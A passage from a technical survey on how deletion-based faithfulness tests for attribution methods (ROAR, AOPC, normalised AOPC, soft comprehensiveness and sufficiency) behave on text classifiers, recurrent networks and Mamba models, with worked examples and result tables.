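$$x = \tfrac{1}{10}\,a z + d\,\eta + \tfrac{1}{10}\,\varepsilon$$

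and the label depends on whether $z$ is positive. The numbers $z$ and $\eta$ and the entries of $\varepsilon$ are random, and $a$ and $d$ are fixed vectors. Only four entries of $a$ differ from zero, so only four features contain any information about $z$. Hooker and colleagues removed the other 12 first. Without retraining, the accuracy of a linear model fell quickly. With retraining, it did not fall until all 12 were gone. They conclude that a test without retraining gives credit to the worst possible ranking.

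The formula also allows a different reading, because the shared noise $d\eta$ is about ten times as large as the signal and affects all 16 features. A linear model can use the 12 "uninformative" features to estimate this noise and subtract it from the other four. The trained model depends on these 12 features, as the fall in accuracy when they are deleted without retraining correctly shows. A retrained model can cancel the noise with the four informative features alone. ROAR therefore correctly identifies which features contain information about the label, but misidentifies which ones the original model used.

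A ranking can even do well in ROAR without describing any model. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023; latest version from a 2026 workshop) blurred the heatmaps of several methods before running the test. Blurring uses only the heatmap, so it cannot add information about the network, yet it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons. The reason seems to be the shape of the removed area. On photographs of birds, removing half of the pixels at random left a retrained network with 71% accuracy, while removing one random rectangle of the same total size left 28%.

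This may explain part of the success of the squared version of SmoothGrad, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that it tends to remove whole objects. Song and colleagues tested only images and say that the bias may take a different form in text. A plausible equivalent is a ranking that puts words from a fixed sentiment dictionary first. Deleting words in that order could greatly lower the accuracy of a retrained review classifier, even though the ranking was made without using the original classifier.

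Retraining can also let the classifier learn the label from which words are masked. The scores explain the correct class, so a method may mask "bad" in negative reviews and leave it in positive ones. A retrained classifier can then learn that reviews with a visible "bad" are positive, which raises its accuracy. Madsen and colleagues argue that this leak can make a method look worse than it is, but never better. It could still change how two methods rank if one leaks more than the other.

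The last objection to retraining is the computation it requires. Hooker and colleagues created 540 altered datasets and trained five networks on each, 2,700 in total. Recursive ROAR with steps of 10% and five runs needs about 50 retrained models for each method and dataset. That is feasible for a small LSTM classifier but much harder for a language model, because the training data would need a separately masked prefix for each predicted word.

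### Training on masked inputs from the start

If a model learns to handle missing words during its ordinary training, a tester can delete words without retraining it, so the model tested is the same one that is in use. Hase and colleagues trained BERT classifiers this way by adding a second copy of every training text, with the same label, in which only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens remained visible. Accuracy on normal texts fell by an average of 0.7 percentage points over six datasets, but accuracy on texts with missing words was up to 22.9 points higher than that of ordinary classifiers.

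They then compared explanation methods on both kinds of classifier. The table shows sufficiency (lower is better) and comprehensiveness (higher is better) on SNLI, in percentage points of the predicted class's probability. Anchors looks for a small set of words that nearly always produces the same prediction. Random search tries many random sets of words and keeps the one that scores best.

| Method | Sufficiency, ordinary | Sufficiency, masked training | Comprehensiveness, ordinary | Comprehensiveness, masked training |
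|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 43.8 | 32.9 | 34.0 | 43.2 |
| LIME | 20.0 | 27.1 | 82.2 | 75.3 |
| Anchors | 11.9 | 31.0 | 55.7 | 48.9 |
| Random search | −1.5 | 15.4 | 87.4 | 84.6 |

Anchors has better sufficiency than LIME on the ordinary classifier but worse after masked training, so the ranking of methods can depend on whether the model was trained on text with missing words. However, LIME beats IG on both measures, with both kinds of training, on all five datasets in the main comparison.

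The negative value for random search means that the ordinary classifier was more confident when given a few selected words than when given the full input, much like the networks in input reduction. Masked training removed this effect on SNLI, but random search still found such sets of words on the other four datasets, so the training does not guarantee sensible confidence on fragments. Random search also optimises the measure directly, so its lead over IG and LIME is weak evidence that it explains the model better.

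Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, extended the idea to any amount of masking. When fine-tuning RoBERTa on each task, they left half of every batch unchanged and masked between 0% and 100% of the tokens in the other half. This did not reduce performance on unmasked texts in any of 16 datasets. They also checked whether masked test texts produced unusual activations compared with randomly masked validation texts. After masked training, they found almost no sign of unfamiliar inputs, except on a few datasets when every token was masked. This check cannot prove that the inputs are familiar, but most deletion tests don't include one.

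They measured faithfulness with the recursive procedure and RACU from the 2021 study, but without retraining. The table compares the two tests for RoBERTa, in percent. All scores here are unsigned.

| Method | Film-review sentences, retraining | Film-review sentences, masked training | bAbI-2, retraining | bAbI-2, masked training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient L2 norm | 26.1 | 40.4 | 57.8 | 96.3 |
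| Gradient × input | 18.6 | 23.5 | 48.1 | 92.0 |
| IG | 32.9 | 45.3 | 42.0 | 98.3 |

The order is the same on the film reviews. On bAbI-2, IG moves from last place to first, although its confidence interval after masked training overlaps the gradient norm's. The two tests use differently trained models, so the change could come from the model as well as from the test.

Keeping the sign made a larger difference. On the film-review sentences, signed IG scored 105.6% and signed occlusion 171.3%, while signed gradient × input scored −12.2%, worse than random. Values above 100% are possible because masking only the words that support the correct label can push the model towards the opposite one. Occlusion was also among the best methods on the other datasets. Masked training removes one likely cause of occlusion's failure on the subtraction task, the model's lack of training on blanks, but it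 doesn't remove occlusion's built-in advantage in deletion tests.

Both studies used transformers, and masked training does not help with a model already trained without it. Madsen and colleagues suggest that next-word models could learn to handle mask tokens if training masked random words in the preceding text and kept the prediction task unchanged. They expect this to be harder than for RoBERTa, whose original training included the mask token, and leave it to future work. They point to *Rationales for Sequential Predictions* (2021), in which Keyon Vafa and colleagues applied a similar idea to next-word models to find small sets of words that explain each prediction.

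## Why scores from different tests are hard to compare

Training a model on masked text makes a deletion test more trustworthy for that model, but it doesn't make the result comparable with those from other papers. Suppose one paper reports an AOPC of 0.25 for IG on an LSTM and another reports 0.40 for SmoothGrad on a GRU. The higher score doesn't show that SmoothGrad is better, because the papers may have replaced deleted words differently, and any ranking, even a random one, may get a high AOPC on the GRU. If the papers also used different tests, the two numbers may measure different things.

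### What stands in for a deleted word

*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) ranked more than 15 attribution methods by their deletion scores for ResNet50, an image classifier. It repeated the test with different replacements for the deleted pixels, including zeros, average colours, random noise and shuffled pixels. The order of the methods changed considerably from one replacement to the next, so a researcher could pick a replacement that favours a particular method. The insertion rankings stayed mostly the same.

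The stability of the insertion rankings does not show that they are reliable. Picard and colleagues measured how unfamiliar each altered image was to the classifier by comparing the activations it produced with those of the nearest training image. On average, about 80% of the insertion score came from unfamiliar images, while most of the deletion score came from familiar ones. They suggest that insertion mainly rewards methods that make the image familiar again in few steps, whatever replacement is used. On a vision transformer, the insertion rankings were slightly unstable too.

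Combining the two tests did not solve the problem. Stefan Blücher and colleagues proposed subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score and found that this gave consistent rankings. Picard and colleagues tested ten replacements and 12 attribution methods and found that the rankings still depended on the replacement. They attribute the different results to the earlier study's replacements, none of which removed much information.

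Even for a linear model, the best order for deleting features depends on how the test changes them. If the output is $\sum_i w_i x_i + b$, setting feature $i$ to zero lowers it by $w_i x_i$. The best order therefore starts with the largest product, as do the rankings from gradient × input, occlusion and IG with a zero reference. If the test instead adds random noise between 0 and 1 to the feature, the output changes by $w_i/2$ on average, regardless of the feature's value. Picard and colleagues conclude that the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which both return $w_i$, are then optimal. Their proof has the direction wrong, because this noise raises the output most for the features with the largest weights, and a good deletion order should lower it. The claim would hold for noise between −1 and 0.

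For a similar example with text, suppose a linear recurrent model halves its state before adding each new word. Word 1 adds 1 and word 2 adds 0.4, so the output after both words is 0.5 × 1 + 0.4 = 0.9. The model has never been trained on its mask token, whose embedding happens to add −1. The table shows how far the output drops when the test removes each word.

| Replacement | Drop without word 1 | Drop without word 2 | Best word to delete first |
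|---|---|---|---|
| Zero vector | 0.5 | 0.4 | word 1 |
| Mask token | 1.0 | 1.4 | word 2 |
| Nothing (omission) | 0.5 | −0.1 | word 1 |

Masking changes the ranking of the words because the model halves the effect of the mask at position 1 but not at position 2. Omitting word 2 raises the output because word 1 becomes the last word and keeps its full effect. If every position had the same weight, any fixed replacement vector would shift all the drops in output equally and leave the ranking unchanged. Recurrent models are therefore more prone to this problem than a linear classifier that ignores word order.

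IG with a zero reference gives the two words scores of 0.5 and 0.4, and IG with the mask token as its reference gives 1.0 and 1.4. Each version passes the deletion test that replaces words with its own reference vector and fails the other test. Enguehard masked words to delete them when comparing reference inputs, so part of the mask token's large lead over padding may come from using the same token as both reference and replacement. Researchers can check for this effect by testing each version of IG with both replacements.

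### Removing information without creating strange inputs

Picard and colleagues want a replacement to remove the information in a region and keep the image close to the training data. None of the existing replacements they tested did both well. Those that lowered the classifier's logits most also moved the image furthest from the training data. Many were also not neutral, because the classifier confidently predicted a class for an image made entirely of the replacement.

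Filling a deleted region with a generative model makes the image look natural but can put the deleted information back. Picard and colleagues use the example of a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A correct heatmap ranks the snow first, the test deletes it, and the generative model generates new snow from the surrounding pixels. The prediction hardly changes, so the correct heatmap gets a bad score.

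They propose a replacement that depends on the model but not on the image. An optimiser searches for an image $x^*$ that makes all activations in the classifier's second-to-last layer as close to zero as possible:

$$x^* = \arg\min_{x} \lVert f_{\ell}(x) \rVert_2^2$$

Here $f_\ell$ is the classifier up to that layer. To keep the result natural-looking, the search varies only the phases of the image's frequencies and holds their strengths at the dataset average. Only the last layer's biases then contribute to the logits. This replacement removed more information than the others while staying closer to the training data. However, the search may not find the best image. Each model also needs its own image, so scores from two models would come from different replacements.

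The same trade-off exists for text, but the remedy does not transfer directly because zero activations are not necessarily neutral in a recurrent network. In Hao's automaton LSTM, for example, a zero hidden state erased everything the network had read.

Zero vectors and untrained mask tokens are like unfamiliar patches in an image. Deleting a word avoids them but shifts the remaining words. Having a language model choose a replacement that fits the context keeps the text natural but can repeat the husky problem. In "The film was ___ and I walked out", the language model would probably supply another negative word.

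An evaluator can easily repeat one of the image tests on text by feeding the model a passage containing only the replacement and checking its prediction. If a sentiment classifier is 95% sure that twenty mask tokens are a negative review, masking a word adds negative evidence as well as removing the word. Failing this check is a good reason to choose another replacement, although passing it does not show that the replacement is neutral inside a real sentence. Reporting results for two or three replacements would also show whether a method's lead depends on which one is used.

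### The model sets the range of possible scores

In the example with three words, two of which are substitutes, the deletion area is 0.633 for the best order and 0.733 for the worst. The ranking can therefore change the area by only a tenth of its possible range, so most of the score depends on the model rather than the ranking.

Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) show in *Normalized AOPC* how much these limits differ between models. They delete all $N$ words one at a time and average the drop over the $N$ steps. They call this average comprehensiveness if they start with the highest-scoring word and sufficiency if they start with the lowest-scoring one. Their sufficiency differs from the ERASER benchmark's, although lower is better in both.

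They illustrate the problem with four small models, each with four inputs that are all 1 and an output of 1. The table also includes the average AOPC over all 24 possible orders, which is the expected score of a random ranking.

| Output of the model | Lowest AOPC | Highest AOPC | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 0.4x₄ | 0.500 | 0.750 | 0.625 |
| 0.1x₂ + 0.7x₃ + 0.2x₄ | 0.350 | 0.900 | 0.625 |
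| 0.7(x₁ or x₂) + 0.3(x₃ or x₄) | 0.325 | 0.600 | 0.417 |
| 0.7(x₁ and x₂) + 0.3(x₃ and x₄) | 0.650 | 0.925 | 0.833 |

For the two linear models, the correct attribution score for each input is its weight. These weights get a test score of 0.75 on the first model and 0.90 on the second, because the second relies mostly on one input, so its output falls sooner as inputs are removed. A random ranking scores 0.833 on the "and" model, higher than the best possible ranking on the "or" model, because removing either input of an "and" pair removes the pair's whole contribution.

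Edin and colleagues therefore rescale the AOPC of a ranking $r$ by the lowest and highest values that any ranking of the same text could reach on the same model:

$$\mathrm{NAOPC}(r) = \frac{\mathrm{AOPC}(r) - \mathrm{AOPC}_{\min}}{\mathrm{AOPC}_{\max} - \mathrm{AOPC}_{\min}}$$

In the three-word example, the limits are 0.225 and 0.300. Occlusion's order (3, 1, 2) has an AOPC of 0.250, so its normalised score is (0.250 − 0.225) / 0.075 = 0.33. The order 1, 2, 3 scores 1, and the order 1, 3, 2 scores 0, although it is the best order for insertion. Normalisation makes the deletion score easier to read, but the best order for deletion still differs from the best order for insertion.

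Finding the exact limits requires trying all $N!$ orders, which is feasible only for very short texts. For longer ones, Edin and colleagues use beam search, which builds an order one word at a time. At each step, it tries every remaining word as the next deletion and keeps only the $B$ best partial orders. The search runs once for the highest AOPC and once for the lowest, and needs about $BN^2$ runs of the model. For BERT with $B = 5$, a text of 100 tokens took about a minute on one graphics card and a text of 512 tokens about ten minutes. Models trained on the AG News dataset needed $B = 1{,}000$ before the limits stopped changing, possibly because several words must be deleted together before the prediction changes.

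### What normalisation changed

The experiments covered 12 classifiers based on BERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, and eight attribution methods, including IG, gradient × input and occlusion. The highest possible AOPC on short Yelp reviews was around 0.3 for a RoBERTa model trained on film reviews and around 0.8 for a BERT model trained on Yelp. An AOPC of 0.25 is therefore close to the maximum for the first model but poor for the second.

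The next table shows Kendall's rank correlation between the rankings before and after normalisation (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation).

| Dataset | Order of models, comp. | Order of models, suff. | Order of methods, comp. | Order of methods, suff. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Film-review sentences | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Full film reviews | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
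| SNLI | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| AG News | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

Normalisation changed the order of the attribution methods within one model only a little. It can't change that order for a single text, since every method's score goes through the same formula. It can change the order of the methods' averages over many texts, because texts with a narrow range then count for more. The order of the models changed much more, especially for sufficiency on the first two datasets and comprehensiveness on AG News.

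Edin and colleagues list eleven studies whose comparisons between models are now in doubt. One is Hase and colleagues' study of masked training. The scores of its ordinary and specially trained classifiers are not directly comparable, but the order of the methods within each classifier still is. Similarly, REAT scored higher on the LSTM than on the bidirectional GRU in Du and colleagues' clause-deletion test, but this does not show that it explains the LSTM better.

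Normalised scores are still not fully comparable, because the chance level, the score a random ranking gets, varies. It is 0.50 on both linear models in the earlier table, 0.33 on the "or" model and 0.67 on the "and" model. In the three-word example it is 0.44, so a reader who knows only the limits could easily miss that occlusion's 0.33 there is worse than chance.

*Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) uses the random ranking differently, dividing each score by that of a random attribution so that values above 1 are better than chance. With comprehensiveness, the correct attributions for the two linear models would then score 1.20 and 1.44, so the chance level would be the same for both models but the upper limit would still differ. Reporting the limits together with the random result would avoid both problems.

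Even after normalisation, some models scored much lower than others. On longer Yelp reviews, the best method, DecompX (which traces contributions through all the layers of a transformer), had a normalised comprehensiveness of 0.75 for BERT and 0.44 for RoBERTa, both trained on film reviews. Edin and colleagues suspect that this RoBERTa model combines words in ways that the attribution methods don't assume. Its upper limit may also come from unusual sets of deleted words that confuse it. The search for the limit looks for the largest drop, whatever causes it, so the limit depends on what replaces the deleted words, just as an ordinary AOPC does.

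For a recurrent language model, the limits differ at every position in the text. Normalisation would put a very unlikely word, such as the second "ual" in the example from Sundararajan and colleagues, on the same scale as one with a probability of 0.9. It would also magnify tiny fluctuations, because it divides by the difference between the limits. All 12 models in the experiments were transformers, so the results don't show how widely the limits vary between LSTMs.

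### Soft tests and the amount of text that survives

Deletion tests use scores only to rank words. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (Zhao and Aletras, 2023) introduces tests that also use the sizes of the scores. These tests blank part of each word's embedding, by an amount that depends on the word's score, instead of removing whole words. If a word's score $a_t$ is 0.7, the soft comprehensiveness test sets each entry of its embedding to zero with a probability of 0.7, while the soft sufficiency test keeps each entry with a probability of 0.7. Zhao and Aletras also hoped that partly blanked words would be less unfamiliar to the model than missing ones.

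Let $D_{\text{remove}}$ and $D_{\text{keep}}$ be the drops in the predicted class's probability in the two tests, and $D_0$ the drop when every embedding is zero. Negative drops count as zero. The scores are

$$\text{soft comprehensiveness} = \frac{D_{\text{remove}}}{D_0}, \qquad \text{soft sufficiency} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{keep}}}{D_0}$$

and higher is better for both. Dividing by $D_0$ adjusts for how much the model reacts to losing the whole text, but not for the best and worst results that an attribution could achieve.

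Zhao and Aletras evaluated the tests by counting how often each gave a real attribution a better score than a random one. They used four text classification tasks, transformer classifiers and five attribution methods.

| Test | Whole words removed or kept | Soft version |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 0.394 | 0.529 |
| Sufficiency | 0.349 | 0.462 |

The soft versions did better in 16 of 18 comparisons, but guessing would score 0.5 if there were no ties. The low values for whole words may partly reflect ties, which count against a test and are more likely when negative drops are set to zero. Even so, a test that ranks real attributions above random ones 53% of the time provides little information about any single text.

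The two kinds of test also rank attribution methods differently. Of the five methods, IG beat its random counterpart most often under ordinary comprehensiveness (0.428) but ranked fourth under the soft version (0.516). DeepLIFT moved from fourth to first. The soft test has a flaw that affects some methods more than others, so IG's lower rank there is not clear evidence against it.

Huang and Chan point out that a method's average score determines how much of the input each test keeps or removes. Suppose one method gives three words scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and another gives them 0.5, 0.2 and 0.05. Both methods rank the words in the same order, but on average the sufficiency test keeps 80% of the input for the first method and 25% for the second, and the comprehensiveness test removes those same percentages. The first method therefore has an advantage in both tests.

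If a method gives every word a score of 1, the sufficiency test keeps the whole text and the comprehensiveness test blanks all of it. Both scores are then 1, although the heatmap doesn't show which words matter. Ordinary deletion tests avoid this problem because they remove the same number of words for every method.

The proposed correction raises all scores to a power $\alpha$, chosen separately for each attribution so that the average equals a fixed target $\pi$:

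$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m} a_t^{\alpha} = \pi$$

Here $m$ is the number of words, and a simple numerical search finds $\alpha$. For the two methods above and a target of 0.5, the result is:

| Original scores | Average | α | Corrected scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 | 0.80 | 3.28 | 0.71, 0.48, 0.31 |
| 0.5, 0.2, 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.74, 0.49, 0.27 |

The corrected scores are almost the same and would produce almost the same test results. A method that gives every word 0.9 now gives every word 0.5, so the test blanks words at random and the method loses its advantage. Huang and Chan repeat the test for targets between 0 and 1 and report the area under the resulting curve. High sufficiency at a low target means a few words provide most of the evidence.

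The correction keeps the ranking of the words but changes the relative sizes of their scores, which the soft tests are meant to evaluate. It also can't always reach the target average. If a method gives 90% of the words a score of exactly 0, no positive $\alpha$ can raise the average above 0.1. Signed scores need rescaling to between 0 and 1 before either version of the test can use them, and the choice of rescaling also affects the result.

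On the transformers Llama and Mistral, Huang and Chan found that their own method, Grad-ELLM, did well on corrected soft comprehensiveness, but no method dominated on corrected soft sufficiency, so even these fairer tests did not produce a single winner. They used a later version of the soft tests, which keeps or blanks each whole word with a probability set by the word's score. Each altered text therefore looks like one from an ordinary deletion test, and most of the hoped-for gain in familiarity to the model is lost.

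This later form also measures the change in the entire next-word distribution, and not just in one word's probability. With $p_i$ and $p'_i$ as the probabilities of word $i$ before and after the change, it uses the Hellinger distance:

$$H(p, p') = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \sqrt{\sum_i \big(\sqrt{p_i} - \sqrt{p'_i}\big)^2}$$

This suits open-ended text, where many next words may be acceptable, but it does not quite match an attribution that explains one chosen word. For example, if the attribution explains the prediction of "are", deleting a word that only shifts probability between "cat" and "dog" still changes $H$.

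Huang and Chan also run a version in which the transformer's attention weights stay fixed at their values for the original text, so the test measures only what each word contributes through those weights. The closest equivalent in an LSTM would be to freeze the gates. Such a test would favour LRP with the signal-take-all rule and, like that rule, would miss any word that acts only by opening a gate.

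### Do the tests make the same claim?

Suppose two tests use the same model, text and replacement, and both account for chance. They can still rank two explanations in opposite ways. Shanklin and colleagues prove this for comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity, a measure that Chih-Kuan Yeh and colleagues introduced in 2019. Infidelity compares the change in output that the scores predict with the actual change:

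$$\mathrm{INFD}(R) = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\big(R \cdot I - [s(x) - s(x - I)]\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $R$ is the list of scores, $I$ is a random change to the input, and $s$ is the target score. If we code present words as 1 and missing words as 0, $R \cdot I$ is the sum of the removed words' scores.

The proof uses the four-feature model from the earlier discussion of occlusion. The model outputs 20 when all features are present, and removing one feature lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the feature. For infidelity, $I$ removes one feature at random. The other two measures use the two highest-scored features.

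| Scores for features 1 to 4 | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each measure has a different winner. The first explanation consists of the occlusion scores, so it perfectly predicts the effect of removing any single feature. But features 1 and 2 alone produce an output of only 1, and removing both leaves features 3 and 4, which produce an output of 6. The example contains no noise or approximation, so better measurement could not make the three results agree.

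The choice of $I$ can also determine which method scores best on infidelity. Removing single words guarantees occlusion a perfect score. If $I$ always removed the whole text, any complete method would get a perfect score, including IG with a matching reference input. A study that reports infidelity without saying which changes it used omits the most important setting.

Shanklin and colleagues explain such conflicts by separating each test into the altered inputs it uses, the response it counts as favourable, and how it combines the results. They rewrite eight existing measures in this form. AOPC and comprehensiveness, for example, count the same response as favourable and differ only in which inputs they compare. The rewritten measures rank explanations exactly as the originals do, so Shanklin and colleagues argue that the measures define different quantities rather than estimating the same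 one imperfectly. Evaluators therefore have to choose which quantity to measure based on how the heatmap will be used.

This advice is often practical for debugging. If a developer suspects that a review classifier's prediction depends only on "7 / 10", sufficiency is the natural test, because it keeps only those tokens. If the developer wants to know whether the prediction would change without the rating, comprehensiveness fits better. Someone who plans to add up the scores of the words in a phrase needs infidelity, measured by removing phrases from the input.

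Knowing what an attribution will be used for does not always determine which method is right. Shanklin and colleagues examine credit denials in the United States, where a lender must state the principal reasons. In their example, a short credit history and high use of existing credit raise the model's risk score by 4, but only when they occur together. Late payments raise it by 3 and recent credit inquiries by 2.5. The Shapley value assigns 2 to each of the first two factors, so a notice with two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the short history or the high credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the listed factors.

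The unnamed factors would be more useful to an applicant looking for an error in the record. But ranking each factor by the effect of correcting it alone does not always work. If either of two factors is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting only one changes nothing, so neither would appear in the notice. Occlusion has the same problem when inputs can substitute for each other. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the purpose gives reasons for and against a ranking, but not a complete rule.

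### Could the disagreement be measurement error?

Earlier researchers took disagreement between tests as a sign that the tests are unreliable. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) borrows methods from psychology for checking whether different examiners and different questionnaires give consistent results. It treats each attribution method as a test taken by the network and each image as an examiner.

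Their experiments used one image classifier with 86% accuracy, four attribution methods and an edge detector, which produces plausible heatmaps without using the network. They computed AOPC twice, once deleting the highest-scored pixels first and once deleting the lowest-scored first. They also computed the correlation between pixels' scores and the drop caused by changing each pixel alone. They replaced pixels with either the average colour or random colours.

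To check whether different images lead to the same ranking of the methods, they used Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha_K = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{observed}}}{D_{\text{chance}}}$$

The statistic compares the disagreement between the images' rankings with the disagreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means every image gives the same ranking, and 0 means the rankings are no more alike than random ones. The researchers also checked whether the measures rise and fall together when applied to the same heatmaps.

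Tomsett and colleagues found that the measures could vary widely between images, were sensitive to details such as the replacement used, and did not seem to capture the same property. They conclude that rankings of attribution methods based on such measures can be untrustworthy. They also note that reliability is necessary but not sufficient for a measure to be valid.

Shanklin and colleagues would also expect a lack of agreement between perfectly accurate tests of different claims, so the lack of agreement between measures doesn't show which of the two views is right. Disagreement between images looks more like error, because the measure stays the same. But it can also occur without error, since one method can be better on some inputs and worse on others. Occlusion, for example, should do badly on reviews that contain both "dull" and "boring" and better on reviews with only one of them.

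Shanklin and colleagues prove that scores can disagree without any error, but their proof does not show how much of the disagreement in published results has a cause other than error. They accept that some choices, such as what replaces deleted features, could be either a source of error or part of the claim being tested. If the intended use requires a realistic text without the word, a zero vector approximates that text poorly and the resulting difference is an error, but if the use concerns how the model handles blanks, the zero vector is part of the claim.

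Repeating a test unchanged would show how much its results vary by chance. Tomsett and colleagues did not need this check because their attribution methods and network were deterministic. SmoothGrad, however, uses random noise and the soft tests use random masks, so their results can change from run to run. If two runs on the same LSTM and sentences rank the methods differently, the difference comes from this randomness rather than from the claim being tested.

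## Deletion tests on Mamba and on generated text

Transformers dominate language modelling, but researchers still build and study recurrent language models. Two prominent families are Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in 2023, and RWKV. *Where a Model Sends Its Own Repeated Token* (2026) compares nineteen models, four of them from these families. Other designs include xLSTM, a 2024 revision of the LSTM by Hochreiter and colleagues, and hybrids that combine Mamba layers with attention layers.

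RWKV lets old content in its state decay at every step. Its fifth version holds this state in matrices instead of vectors, as *Don't Pay Attention* (2025) explains. *RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive Dynamic State Evolution* (2025) reports that some RWKV-7 models were much worse at predicting the last word of a passage when the input lacked the special token that normally opens a text. The effect was strongest for small models and weaker for a small transformer. If a deletion test removed this token as though it were a word, the target score could drop sharply for a reason unrelated to the words. The token should therefore stay in place at every step of a test, even in the "empty" input of an insertion test.

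### How Mamba updates its state

Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024), in *MambaLRP*, adapted layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to Mamba and compared it with IG, SmoothGrad and other methods. They write Mamba's recurrence as

$$h_t = \bar A_t h_{t-1} + \bar B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t$$

where $x_t$ is the input to the recurrence at position $t$ and $y_t$ is its output. The matrix $\bar A_t$ sets how much of the old state survives, $\bar B_t$ sets what the new input adds, and $C_t$ sets what the model reads out. They resemble an LSTM's forget, input and output gates, but they depend only on the input around position $t$ and not on the previous state. Deleting a word therefore leaves them unchanged at most later positions in the first layer, whereas in an LSTM every later gate can change. In higher layers they can change at any later position, because those layers read the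 outputs of the layers below.

Gradient × input works badly on this architecture. On film reviews, its scores added up to something far from the logit they were supposed to explain. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues trace the mismatch to three components and change how the gradient passes through each:

- **Activation function.** Mamba uses $x \cdot \sigma(x)$. At $x = -2$ the output is −0.24, but the slope is also negative, so gradient × input gives a score of +0.18, with the wrong sign. MambaLRP treats $\sigma(x)$ as a constant, and the score becomes −0.24.
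- **Recurrence.** The gradient includes the effect of $x_t$ on $\bar A_t$, $\bar B_t$ and $C_t$. MambaLRP treats all three as constants.
- **Output gate.** Each block multiplies the output of the recurrence by a gate computed from the same input. If the two factors are $3x$ and $2x$, then at $x = 1$ the output is 6 and gradient × input gives 12. MambaLRP halves the result.

Gradient × input on the modified network then gives the MambaLRP scores. Treating the matrices as constants follows the same idea as the signal-take-all rule for LSTMs. Halving the result at the output gate splits the relevance equally between the two factors. This equal split failed on the sentiment LSTM, but for Mamba's output gate it scored 1.98 on a deletion measure for film reviews (higher is better), compared with 1.58 when all the relevance went to the recurrence. Without the special treatment of the recurrence,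 the score fell to 0.58, a much larger loss than from leaving out either of the other two changes.

The method treats $\bar A_t$ as a constant, so it misses a word's effect on how much of the earlier state is kept. Suppose the state holds 2 from earlier words, and a new word sets $\bar A_t$ to 0.1 instead of its usual 0.9. The word reduces what remains from 1.8 to 0.2 but gets no credit for this.

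### IG and SmoothGrad on Mamba classifiers

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues fine-tuned Mamba models with 130 million, 1.4 billion and 2.8 billion parameters on four text classification datasets. They deleted the input in steps of 10%, once from the highest score down and once from the lowest score up, and recorded the logit of the predicted class. Their measure is the difference between the two areas:

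$$\Delta A = A_{\text{lowest first}} - A_{\text{highest first}}$$

A random ranking should score about 0, and higher is better. The table gives the results for film-review sentences and for short biographies labelled with one of five medical occupations. Mamba's output is a weighted sum of its inputs, where position $j$ has weight $C_t \bar A_t \cdots \bar A_{j+1} \bar B_j$. The two attention methods use these weights. Attention rollout combines them across layers, and MambaAttr also uses gradients.

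| Method | Reviews, 130M | Reviews, 1.4B | Reviews, 2.8B | Biographies, 130M | Biographies, 1.4B | Biographies, 2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MambaLRP | 1.978 | 1.248 | 1.157 | 3.906 | 4.234 | 7.083 |
| MambaAttr | 1.190 | 0.626 | 0.341 | 3.126 | 3.006 | 5.326 |
| Attention rollout | 0.657 | 0.431 | 0.452 | 2.228 | 1.076 | 2.241 |
| IG | 0.857 | 0.216 | 0.322 | 1.296 | 1.065 | 1.937 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.377 | −0.383 | −0.675 | 1.661 | −2.300 | −1.908 |
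| Gradient × input | 0.078 | −0.106 | −0.043 | 0.200 | −0.634 | −1.434 |
| Random | −0.012 | −0.106 | 0.007 | 0.044 | −0.014 | −0.037 |

SmoothGrad beats IG on the smallest model but does worse than random on the two larger ones. The same happens on the other two datasets, except that the two methods tie on the smallest model for one of them. In all 12 combinations of model and dataset, MambaLRP is best and IG beats random.

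The noise setting may explain SmoothGrad's collapse. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues list a single noise standard deviation of 0.15, taken from the original work on images. If the larger models have smaller embeddings, the same noise would disturb them more. Ding and Koehn had scaled the noise to their LSTM's embeddings. IG may also have done worse because it used only 30 steps. The results are good evidence that default settings are unreliable on Mamba, but weaker evidence about what either method could achieve with tuning.

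As with AOPC, the sizes of these scores are not comparable across models, so IG's drop from 0.857 to 0.216 on reviews does not show that IG explains the larger model less well.

### What MambaLRP shares with its test

The deletion test measures the same logit that MambaLRP passes backwards. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues specify what replaces deleted input only for images, where deleted pixels become zero. If deleted words become zero vectors too, the method and the test also share a reference input. MambaLRP applies gradient × input to a more nearly linear network, so its scores come close to predicting how deleting a single word changes the logit, apart from the effect of changes in the quantities it holds constant. Those quantities do change in the real model, which the test runs, so the test can still penalise MambaLRP for missing a word that acts only through $\bar A_t$.

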